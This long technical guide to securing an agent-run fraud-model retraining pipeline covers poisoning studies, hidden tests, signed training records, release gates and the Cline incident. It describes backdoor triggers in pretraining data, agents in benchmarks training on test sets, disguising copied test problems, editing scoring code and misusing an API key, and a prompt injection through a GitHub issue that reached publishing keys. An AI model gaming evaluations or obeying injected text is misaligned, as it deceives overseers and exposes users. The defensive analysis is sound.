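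A training agent with write access to the training store could delete the slow frauds that its candidate model misses. If it could write to a shared model folder, it could overwrite last week's model, which the marketplace needs in case it has to switch back. Either could happen without bad intent. For example, an agent clearing disk space after a failed run could easily delete the wrong model.

If the agent can read the test orders, it can train the candidate on them, and the candidate will then score very well on the test without doing any better on next week's orders. Write access to the scoring code is worse, because one edited line can raise any candidate's score while the data and the model still look normal.

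The data agent shouldn't also build the test set, because it could mislabel training and test orders in the same way, and testing wouldn't reveal the error. Instead, a fixed script that Ben owns, running under an account no agent can use, can draw the test orders from the order database and label them using the payment processor's chargebacks. This also gives Ben an independent count of frauds, which he lacked when every agent shared retrain-bot.

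The training agent still needs feedback, so it can set aside part of its training set and test on that as often as it needs. Ben's hidden test should score few candidates, because repeated scoring leaks information about the test. Suppose the agent submits 20 candidates that each really catch 70% of fraud, and the test contains 200 frauds. Chance moves each score by about three points, so the best of the 20 would score about 76% if their errors were independent. Similar models miss similar orders, which would make the top score less inflated, but the agent would still be choosing a candidate by luck.

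### How few planted records it takes

Data poisoning means planting records in a training set so that the model learns something an attacker wants. One form is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A backdoored fraud model might catch other fraud as usual but approve any order with a particular gift message.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute,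 trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

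Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later planted a more dangerous one. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain three small models, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The poisoned documents taught the models to download and run an attacker's script whenever they saw a file path containing the word "anthropic".

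The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. This measure overstates how reliable the attack is on a single try, but an attacker with many victims gets many tries. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. Before they became agents, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so an ordinary test did not reveal the poisoning.

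Later training on clean data sometimes deactivates a backdoor planted through poisoned data, but an operator can't count on it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a clean round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, deactivated a backdoor from the previous training stage. However, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was almost unchanged after the same kind of training.

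The marketplace's fraud model is probably a classifier that works on tables of orders, not a language model. Such classifiers are also vulnerable. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier work that planted strong backdoors in XGBoost, a popular program for building them, including one version that left every label unchanged. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in simple image classifiers worked at least 96.7% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 3.3 points, but that study poisoned up to a fifth of the data. The figure of 250 applies to language models, and none of this work shows how many planted orders a fraud model would need.

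### Who may write training data

Even without an exact number for fraud models, percentages are a poor way to limit changes to training data. If the marketplace trains on a million orders, a rule that lets someone relabel up to 1% of them without review allows 10,000 changes. Spot checks have a similar problem. If 250 orders are planted and Dalia reads a random 1% of the total, she can expect to find only two or three planted orders among the 10,000 she reads, and those may look normal. The marketplace should limit manual changes to a small number a week and have a second person review any beyond that.

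Permission to edit labels deserves as much protection as permission to add orders. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack that changes only labels. Changing 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images made the resulting model misclassify 99.7% of the targeted images that carried the trigger, while ordinary accuracy fell by about three points. At the marketplace, anyone who can edit the labelling script, or the file that sets the waiting period for chargebacks, can therefore alter the training data.

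Dey and Islam also tested ways to find the false labels. One check compares each image's label with those of the most similar images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this check scored 0.546 on one pair of classes when it judged similarity using a model trained on the suspect labels, and 0.967 when it used a public model not trained on them. This is a reason not to rely on the current fraud model to find bad labels, since it was trained on labels that the same data agent wrote. Even Dey and Islam's preferred check left about a quarter of the attack working on three of the four class pairs, and an attacker who knew the method could get past it.

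Some poisoning needs no permissions. A fraudster can place real orders with the same odd gift message, pay for them and never dispute the charge, and the data agent will correctly label every one as honest. A few hundred cheap orders might cost a few thousand dollars, and the fraudster keeps the goods. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studied a comparable route for AI agents, in which the attacker tampers with the environment where an operator collects training examples, without touching the finished dataset. It also found that agents poisoned directly did their ordinary tasks as well as clean ones, so monitoring their performance didn't expose the backdoor. To defend against outsiders, the marketplace has to look for unusual features that many orders share and know where each order came from.

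*CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in models of tabular data, lists two other ways to insert a backdoor: altering the training code and editing the model's parameters after training. Freezing the dataset doesn't prevent either one, so the training job should load its code from a place the training agent can't write to, and the output folder should lock as soon as the job ends.

### What agents do when they train and are scored

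*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a job much like the marketplace's. Each agent had ten hours, internet access and one powerful graphics processor to raise a small language model's score on a named benchmark. Four models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The agents chose their own data and methods, but the instructions prohibited training on test questions, editing the scoring code or substituting another model. Afterwards, a language-model judge checked for contaminated training data and swapped models. Flagged runs received only the untrained model's score.

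The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for versions trained by the models' own developers. In an extended set of runs, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Some agents downloaded the test set and trained on it. Others copied test problems into their scripts as "synthetic" examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed the copied functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted a model that the model's developer had already trained. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent had edited the scoring code to inflate its results.

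Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more. Their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second with 21.6% and had no flags.

A rule can lose its effect over a long job. In one run, the agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, had an API key to OpenAI's models because the scoring program needed it, and the instructions barred any other use. The agent noted the restriction about two and a half hours in. At around seven hours, after several failed attempts, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context by then. A key that only the scoring program could use would have prevented this whether or not the rule was still in context.

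In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) deleted four rules from the PostTrainBench instructions, including the bans on using test data and editing the scoring code. Agents then cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four runs with the rules in place. The difference is large, but the runs were few and varied in length and in the model the agent had to train.

Their main experiment is larger, and closer to fraud detection because it uses tables of data. Each of three tasks contained a shortcut that raised the score on a visible test but failed on a hidden one. Across seven agents, judges classified 57.1% of runs as cheating. The rate was highest, at 82.5%, where records from the same source, such as one customer, appeared in both the training data and the visible test. An agent could then look up a customer's past results instead of learning a general pattern. Fraud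 data has the same problem, since a buyer with three frauds in the training set may also appear in the test set. If Ben wants to know how a candidate treats new buyers, his script should keep all of each buyer's orders in one set.

Agents also cheat on tasks other than training models. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents tasks in ten areas, such as mathematics, writing and programming, and planted opportunities to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. These rates probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the agents were given opportunities to cheat, but a training agent with access to the test set has such an opportunity too.

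### What instructions prevent and what isolation prevents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, tested how an agent's score on fixing software bugs changes when it cannot look up the answers. They ran 60 trials with an agent built on the model Qwen3.8-27B. In the usual setup, the agent could search the internet and read the project's full version history, which included the later fix. It used one of these shortcuts in 19 trials and solved 65% of the tasks. After the researchers deleted the later history and blocked the network, it used no shortcuts and solved 50%. It solved only nine fewer tasks, although it had used shortcuts in 19 trials, so it could probably have fixed some of those bugs without them.

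The measures below come from different tasks and agents, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Measure | Source | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule against shortcuts, seven agents | Prasad and colleagues | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| "Don't cheat!", GPT-6 Astra | Phan and colleagues | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| "Don't cheat!", Gemini 3.8 Flash | Phan and colleagues | 74.9% | 58.9% |
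| History deleted and network blocked, Qwen3.8-27B | Liu and colleagues | 31.7% | 0% |

Instructions work best on an agent that will follow a rule once it knows the rule applies. They take almost no effort to add, and for GPT-6 Astra they removed most of the problem. But an operator can't tell in advance how a given model will respond. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the rule cut GPT-5.4's cheating from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more with it. Small trials can also mislead. In a test with three runs per version, asking agents to log their experiments seemed to eliminate cheating. In the main experiment, the researchers strengthened the request by asking agents to judge whether each logged attempt was valid, and the cheating rate was 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it.

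Isolation doesn't depend on which model runs the agent. If Chen replaces the model next month, the new one still won't have access to the test orders. Isolation matters even more when the pipeline trains an agent by rewarding its successes. In a training run where Liu and colleagues left the version history in place, the share of attempts that searched it for the fix rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 updates, because the training rewarded the search. An operator can correct an inflated score by removing the agent's access to the answers and testing again, but has to retrain a model that has learned to look for them.

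But isolation helps only if it is in force. The clean-up that deletes the version history can fail without stopping the job, and in one run Liu and colleagues discovered only after 240 updates that the clean-up was missing. They now confirm that no trace of the later history remains. Each sandbox also tries to reach addresses that should be blocked, and stops if one responds. The marketplace's training job could similarly begin by trying to read a test order and to open the scoring code for writing, and halt if either attempt succeeded.

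A sealed test can still be bad. In nearly a third of the 17,861 programming tasks that Liu and colleagues examined, a plausible but wrong fix received full marks. Ben's test would have a similar flaw if it measured only the average across all buyers.

### A record the training agent cannot write

When the job ends, Ben receives a model file and a claim about how it was made. To check the claim, he needs a record from a source other than the training agent. The platform that runs the job can create this record in four steps.

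1. Before training starts, the platform computes a content hash of everything that goes in: the dataset, the starting model if there is one, the code and the settings. A content hash is the kind of fingerprint that protects Ben's approvals. The common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.
2. During training, the platform notes the environment, such as the software versions and the machine.
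3. When training ends, it hashes everything that came out, including the candidate, the logs and the measurements.
4. It puts all of this in one statement and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from the key's holder and that nobody has changed it since.

A signed statement of this kind is an attestation. The open framework in-toto, which is used to secure software supply chains, provides a standard format for recording each step's "materials" (what went in) and "products" (what came out). The dataset hash in the data agent's products has to match the one in the training job's materials, and the candidate that Ben tested has to match the one that training produced. If someone swapped the dataset between collection and training, the hashes would differ, and the release gate could hold the model.

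A training agent that held the signing key could train on one dataset and sign a record naming another. The record must therefore be signed by a component that observes the job directly and that the agent can't interfere with.

### AIBoMGen and its single key

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built on this principle. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface, and can't run any other code on the platform. A worker program fetches the files, trains the model in an isolated container and hashes the inputs and outputs. It then signs an in-toto record together with an "AI bill of materials", a structured list of what went into the model. Anyone who receives the model can upload these documents to check the signatures, or upload a file to check that it matches its recorded hash.

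Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a single machine, and hashing a very large dataset would take longer, but the added time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The restrictions are harder to accept, because AIBoMGen supports only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) with TensorFlow, so a fraud model built with XGBoost couldn't run on it. Hardware that verifies the code running inside it could eventually allow developers more freedom, though they would then depend on that hardware. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production.

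They also acknowledge that a well-formed but poisoned dataset would pass unnoticed. The platform would accurately record the hash of the poisoned data and sign it. Once someone discovers the poisoning, though, people can use that record to find which models were trained on the dataset.

A more serious weakness is that one platform key signs everything. Whoever stole it could forge records for any developer and any model, and the forgeries would pass every signature check. After discovering the theft, the platform's operator would have trouble telling genuine records from forged ones unless it had kept a separate copy of the records that the thief couldn't alter.

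Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest replacing keys regularly and keeping them in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never reveals the key. They also propose giving each organisation or project its own key, which would limit the damage if one were stolen. But an organisation that controls its own key can sign a false account of its training, which a neutral platform was supposed to prevent. Requiring signatures from both the organisation and the platform would keep both protections.

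The marketplace can apply the same idea on a small scale, with separate keys for the data, training and evaluation records. Each key would sit in a hardware module that signs only for the platform's recorder for that step. A thief who could use the training key could then fake a training run but not its test results. Chen administers the module and could let the wrong job use a key, so a second person must confirm any change to those settings, as with a new role. An outsider would still have to trust the marketplace, which controls all three keys. If a bank or regulator wanted stronger evidence, the marketplace could have an outside company run the training platform and hold its signing key.

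## Setting release policy and checking each candidate against it

Ben can use a signed training record to establish which data and code produced a candidate. Whether the candidate is good enough to release depends on the release policy, so someone has to write that policy and control changes to it. A program called the release gate then checks every candidate's evidence and approvals against the policy and either releases or holds the candidate.

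### Who writes the policy

The marketplace's rules for releasing a fraud model fit on one page. A candidate must catch at least as much fraud as the current model on the same hidden test. It may block at most 1% of honest orders overall and at most 2% of honest orders from first-time buyers. The software packages it runs on must have passed a security scan within the past 30 days.

Suppose the limit is 1% and a candidate blocks 1.1% of honest orders. Ana can give good reasons for raising the limit to 1.2%: the 1% was arbitrary, the candidate catches more fraud, and the test has a margin of error. She may be right about all of this, but she already knows which number would let the candidate through, and next month she could make an equally good case for 1.3%. If she could also edit the limit, it would never stop a model she wanted to release. Ben should own the policy instead, because a limit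 that is either too high or too low causes him trouble.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US bank regulators on April 17, 2026, calls this kind of check "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The guidance also mentions that conflicts of interest can arise between groups that develop models and groups that validate them. It is non-binding. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so at a large bank it would apply to a fraud model like the marketplace's but not to the agents that retrain it.

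According to the same guidance, a validation's quality depends more on its rigour than on reporting lines. An independent policy owner who doesn't understand the model may leave out the rule that matters, and a harmful candidate will then pass without anyone cheating. Ana knows that the model is weakest on buyers with no history, so she should propose rules and comment on drafts, though she doesn't make the final decision. GitLab's *Policies*, a guide to enforcing rules on its code-hosting service, similarly recommends that security and compliance teams define the rules in consultation with developers, who should have no way to disable or bypass them.

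### How a rule changes

The marketplace can change its policy in four steps.

1. Anyone, including Ana, proposes an exact edit to the policy file. The proposal gives a reason and lists the recent candidates that would have had a different result under the new rule.
2. Someone who neither wrote the proposal nor builds candidates approves or refuses it. This is usually Ben. When Ben makes the proposal, the finance director decides.
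3. The system stores the new text with a version number, the date it takes effect and the names of both people. It also keeps every earlier version.
4. From that date, the gate holds any candidate that the pipeline prepared under the old version.

The marketplace should drop such a candidate instead of resubmitting it, so that a model that has already failed can't pass under a looser limit. Little is lost if Ben schedules ordinary changes between one week's release and the next week's training.

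GitLab's software enforces part of this procedure. It applies a policy change only after someone merges a merge request, a proposed edit that others can review first. It doesn't apply edits that a person or script writes directly to the policy file. Because a merge request can be merged without review, GitLab also recommends requiring approval from designated people. It warns that maintainers of a single project can create rules that interfere with the rules for a whole group of projects.

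Large AI companies can follow the same steps for much broader policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and logs what changed.

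A dated public record is useful because a short edit can change a lot. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to one of its security standards. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and the new footnote excluded other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" on its page of past versions, but it also links to a marked-up copy, so readers can judge the change for themselves. They can less easily judge whether the company follows its own rules. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the risk reports that the policy now requires but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

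### Prompts and settings

The same procedure should apply to prompts and settings, because editing them can change how the marketplace treats customers without any retraining. For example, one sentence in the data agent's instructions determines how long it waits for chargebacks. Such edits are easy to lose track of. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) cites research by Tafreshipour and colleagues, who found that developers often left prompt changes out of the notes describing their updates.

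*Recursive Governance* (2026) treats an edit to an agent's system prompt as a change to the model that requires revalidation. It proposes a registry that stores the fingerprint of each approved prompt. Every time the agent runs, the system compares the prompt in use with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ. Such a registry could have stopped the unapproved Grok edits if the people who made them couldn't also edit the registry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would also record other settings that affect a live system's behaviour and who may change or revert them.

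Approving the text of a prompt doesn't establish what the model will do with it. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers and finds contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. It warns that rules about prompts may give regulators a false sense of control. An operator that only reads a prompt edit before approving it runs the same risk, so it should test the edited prompt as it would a new model.

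The choice of tests matters too. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting most final answers to 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had tested the change for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran. It ran a broader set while investigating complaints about quality, and one of those evaluations showed a 3% drop. The required tests had missed the problem, even though nobody had bypassed a review. Anthropic removed the line on April 20 and promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every later change to that prompt. It also promised to introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

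For larger changes, *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) recommends a written assessment of which groups an edit will affect most and how the organisation will monitor the effects. Before approving a lower threshold, the marketplace would estimate how many more first-time buyers it would block.

Good tests matter even more when an agent proposes changes to its own instructions, as a simulation in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) illustrates. The simulated pipeline screened a lender's customers, and software proposed new instructions and tool settings after a legal rule changed. Reviewers saw every case the pipeline flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they noticed customers it had wrongly flagged but overlooked most of those it had wrongly cleared.

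Akhtyamov first let the system adopt any change that reduced the visible errors, and 309 of the changes it adopted increased the true number of errors. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was to flag fewer people, so in 49 of 90 runs the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. Akhtyamov then added a gate that tested each change on past cases with known answers. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of them increased errors on a separate set of past cases. The data were synthetic and a random search stood in for the language model, so the experiment tests the gate more than the agent. But some errors are also easier to see than others in the marketplace, because an honest buyer whose order it blocks complains at once and a missed fraud may take weeks to appear.

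When the past cases still had labels from the old legal rule, the gate rejected every change, including the correct ones. So if Ben changes the definition of fraud, he needs to relabel the old test orders under the new definition before testing anything on them. A person who answers for the policy should write the definition, but a program can apply it to thousands of orders.

### Six conditions for valid evidence

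Some checks don't need to run every week. The security scan depends only on the list of software packages, so if the list hasn't changed, last week's result is probably still valid. Reusing results saves time and money, but it also means a candidate can pass a check that nobody ran on it.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, define when reuse is acceptable. Their gate works with evidence records, which are signed statements that someone ran a named check on a specific candidate, with the result. A record is valid for a candidate only if it meets all six of these conditions:

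1. The signature comes from a key that the policy authorises for that check.
2. The policy's terms for the check (its inputs, age limit and authorised signers) are the same as when the check ran.
3. The record describes the same intended use, setting and risk level as the candidate.
4. The record covers exactly the inputs that the policy declares for the check, and each input's fingerprint matches the candidate's.
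5. The record is no older than the policy allows.
6. The result is a pass.

The second condition lets Ben shorten the age limit for security scans without invalidating the records of the other checks. The fourth condition matters most in a weekly pipeline. Each new model has a new fingerprint, so last week's accuracy test can't count towards this week's candidate.

A candidate can be released only if it cites the policy now in force and has a valid record for every check that policy requires at the candidate's risk level. The risk level needs its own evidence, because otherwise a team could avoid checks by describing its system as low-risk.

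### Why the gate ignores the planner

The planner is the program that decides which checks to run after a change. Many teams release a candidate once every scheduled check has passed, but if the planner omits a check, all the others can still pass and nobody sees the gap. At the marketplace, Ana's team would probably maintain the planner as part of the training code, so trusting it would let her influence which tests her own candidates face.

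Mukhopadhyay and Nalla have the gate work out the required checks from the policy, without reading the planner's output. A faulty planner can then waste time on unnecessary checks or cause the gate to hold a good candidate, but it can't get a candidate released without the required evidence.

They compared this full gate with two weaker designs. One trusted the planner. The other required a signed, passing record for each mandatory check but didn't verify who had signed it or which version of the model it described. They tested all three against the same nine manipulations and faults.

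| What went wrong | Gate that trusts the planner | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skipped a check after the data changed | Released | Released | Held |
| Evidence came from a different deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone edited a failing result to a pass | Released | Held | Held |
| The model team signed its own result | Released | Released | Held |
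| Evidence had expired | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changed before release | Released | Held | Held |
| A team submitted a high-risk system as low-risk | Released | Released | Held |
| Nobody ran a required check | Released | Held | Held |
| An input missing from the policy's list changed | Released | Released | Released |
| **Total held** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

A genuine signature doesn't prove that the key's owner had the right to sign, or that the result belongs to this candidate. A gate that checks only signatures is the more tempting mistake because signatures make a process look secure.

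The full gate also released both legitimate candidates in the test and checked nine records in less than a thousandth of a second. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed the nine cases themselves, so eight out of nine isn't a rate to expect in practice. They also assumed that nobody had stolen a signing key or tampered with the gate, so the marketplace should put changes to the gate's code through the same procedure as changes to the policy.

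### The input that nobody declared

In the case that passed every gate, a fairness test compared how the model treated different groups. Someone changed the definition of the groups, but the policy didn't list that definition as an input to the test. The old result therefore still met all six conditions, although it described groups the company no longer used. The marketplace could make the same mistake if someone edited a settings file to change the definition of "first-time buyer" from a person with no earlier orders to a person whose account is under 30 days old.

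To find out how common such gaps are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits (saved changes) from 714 public pipelines that used Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a stage only when one of its declared inputs has changed. This rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs. In 3.3% of commits, however, DVC reused at least one result even though undeclared code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. Evaluation stages, whose results a release gate relies on, were the most affected, with 4.9% of their reused results out of date, compared with 2.8% for training stages.

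Most of the changes were harmless. The researchers inspected 40 of the affected commits by hand and confirmed a missing declaration in 36, but the change plausibly altered the result in only 14. One of those was a rewritten system prompt for agents under test. Scaled to all commits, these findings suggest that about 1.2% reused a result that was probably wrong. That estimate depends mostly on reading code, because only three of the 40 affected stages the researchers tried to rerun gave a usable comparison. One of the three had changed. Many of the pipelines were course or personal projects, so a company's rate could differ.

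One was the published pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to produce its initial valuations of homes. In January 2024, a one-line edit changed how the evaluation script limited estimated values before measuring how evenly the model assessed different homes. The office hadn't declared the script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The replay found out-of-date results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the office declared its scripts, and in none of the 141 afterwards. Staff may have rerun the evaluation by hand, so the replay doesn't show that the office ever relied on a wrong figure.

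### Automatic declarations and spot checks

The most effective remedy was to have a program find some of the inputs instead of relying on people to list them all. The program can read a script, follow its references to other code files and add those files to the declaration. The table compares this method with stricter rules.

| Rule for rerunning stages | Stage runs needed | Commits with an out-of-date result | The same, counting software updates |
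|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inputs only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared inputs, imported code and software versions | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after any undeclared change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code removed most of the problem with very little extra work. The marketplace should probably include software versions too, because it has few stages and a new package version can change a model's scores. The automatic list still misses some settings files, so Ben would have to declare the file that defines a first-time buyer himself.

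An operator can also rerun a random sample of the checks it would otherwise reuse and compare the results. If it reruns a fraction r of them at each release, a fault that is present in n releases goes undetected with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 10% and n = 20, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a model is released weekly, 20 releases take nearly five months, which is a long time for a faulty check to stay in use.

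The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes the fault. If only 35% of reruns gave a different result, matching the 14 in 40 commits where the change plausibly mattered, the chance of catching the fault at each release would fall from 10% to 3.5%. The fault would then go undetected through 20 releases about 49% of the time.

Correcting the faults one at a time doesn't help much either. In the replay, rerunning 10% of reused stages and declaring each missing input found reduced the number of affected commits by only 22%, even assuming that every rerun exposed the fault. The reduction was small because developers kept adding new files. Switching a pipeline to automatic declarations after the first discovery reduced the number by 55%, and using them from the start reduced it by 87%. If a spot check at the marketplace finds one missing input, Ben should therefore assume there are others.

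### Files from outside and approved data

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that a company produces its own evidence, which isn't true of a model downloaded from a public site. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate for such files. It uses signed claims about a model's training and tests that refer to the fingerprint of the exact file. Since many public files come without signed claims, the gate also scans each file and can allow, block or quarantine it.

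The gate quarantines files when there is too little evidence to judge them. In one example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run hidden code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it. This is more useful than a plain refusal, but someone has to work through the quarantined files. Tan and colleagues plan to measure that workload but haven't reported results. They acknowledge that scanning a file can't reliably reveal a subtle backdoor.

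*Arya Forge* (Bhatnagar and Marla, 2026) applies a gate to training data instead of models. Forge prepares examples for training language models on financial questions. Both researchers work for Arya.ai, which makes Forge. Each approval belongs to a manifest, a list of fingerprints that identifies an exact set of data. Every record in the set needs exactly one active approval. Forge also recalculates the numbers it can check, because someone can edit an answer after validation and leave its "pass" label in place.

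In 19 test cases, Forge blocked all 11 faulty releases it was meant to stop, including some with expired or incomplete approvals. It also rejected four correct releases because they didn't use the expected wording or layout. In a separate filtering test, the system rejected 20 of 240 good examples, and those 20 were every example of one type of calculation.

Forge accepted one release whose supporting documents had changed after the approval, because it doesn't reopen those documents before an ordinary release. It also accepts the approver's name without verifying it. An operator can therefore use the manifest to prove what was approved, but needs signatures like those in Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's design to prove who approved it. The marketplace could combine the manifest with signatures for manual label changes. The second reviewer would sign the exact list of relabelled orders, and the gate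 would hold any candidate trained on a different list.

### A candidate that the gate holds

One Tuesday, the training job produces a candidate, and Ben's evaluation job tests it. Ana then notices that the learning rate was wrong, corrects it and trains again on the same data. On Wednesday, the planner schedules the main accuracy test for the new candidate. It skips the first-time-buyer test, which Ana's team has set to run only when the data changes. The gate receives these records:

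| Required check | Result | Gate's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud caught | 74%, against 71% for the current model | Valid |
| Honest orders blocked | 0.8%, limit 1% | Valid |
| First-time buyers' honest orders blocked | 1.7%, limit 2% | Not valid, because the fingerprint is that of Tuesday's model |
| Security scan | Pass, 12 days old | Valid, reused |

The gate holds the candidate. Every scheduled check passed and every signature is genuine, so either of the weaker gates would have released it.

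Ben's evaluation job runs the missing test, which takes 20 minutes. The new candidate blocks 2.6% of honest orders from first-time buyers, so the gate holds it again, this time for failing the policy. Ana proposes raising the limit to 3%, since the model catches more fraud than the current one. Ben agrees to consider this for later candidates, but a new limit can't apply to a model the pipeline prepared under the old one. The checkout keeps using last week's model, and Ana starts looking into why the corrected learning rate made the new one block more honest orders from first-time buyers.

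## Publishing with an identity that can neither build nor approve

Suppose Ana fixes the model, the new candidate passes the gate and Ben approves it. The gate then starts the release job, which runs under the publishing identity Dalia is responsible for. This identity may publish one approved candidate, identified by its hash. It can't alter the candidate, build another or approve anything. The job has four steps.

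1. It reads Ben's approval, which names the candidate by its hash.
2. It fetches the candidate from the locked output folder, computes the hash itself and stops if the two differ.
3. It copies the candidate to the live model store, where it can add files but not overwrite or delete them.
4. It changes the setting that names the current model. The live servers compute the hash again as they load the file, and refuse to load anything Ben hasn't approved.

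Without the check on the live servers, someone who stole the publishing token could skip the release job and publish any file. The servers' list of approved hashes therefore has to be stored where the publishing identity can't change it.

Software teams often rebuild a program at release from the source code they tested. Rebuilding a model means retraining it, which could publish a model nobody has tested, because two training runs on the same data can easily produce different models. Converting a finished model's numbers to a more compact format, which engineers often do to make it run faster, can also shift its scores slightly. An order that scored just under the blocking threshold in Ben's test might then score just over it at the checkout. If the marketplace wants the compact version, the training job has to produce it before Ben's evaluation.

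None of the four steps requires judgement, so Dalia can use a short, ordinary program instead of an AI agent. This rules out prompt injection, but the program can still run altered files if someone else can put them where it looks.

### The issue-sorting agent at Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers use automated jobs on GitHub to build and publish new versions. On December 21, 2025, they added a job in which Anthropic's Claude read and sorted each new issue (a bug report or request). Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and that Claude could run shell commands. A stranger could therefore write an issue that led Claude to run the stranger's code.

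Cline had limited the agent to reading the repository's code and writing to issues. The agent couldn't change the code and had no publishing keys. However, its job shared a build cache, which stores downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse, with the job that published test releases every night. Anyone who controlled the agent's job could leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run them with access to the publishing keys.

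The agent's limited rights didn't help because they didn't apply to the cache. GitHub has since explained that it automatically gave every job a credential for the cache, whatever permissions the job's author had set. The two jobs also stored their packages under the same label, as Willison (2026) pointed out, so the nightly job would look for the files that the sorting job could replace.

Cline's nightly job published only test releases, but its keys could also publish to production. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains why in *Clinejection* (2026). The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a key to a publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both its test and production extensions. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can tie a key to a single package, but Cline used the same package for test and production versions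 of its command-line tool. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but someone with a test key could publish one without it.

### The key that survived its replacement

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the sorting job and begun replacing its keys.

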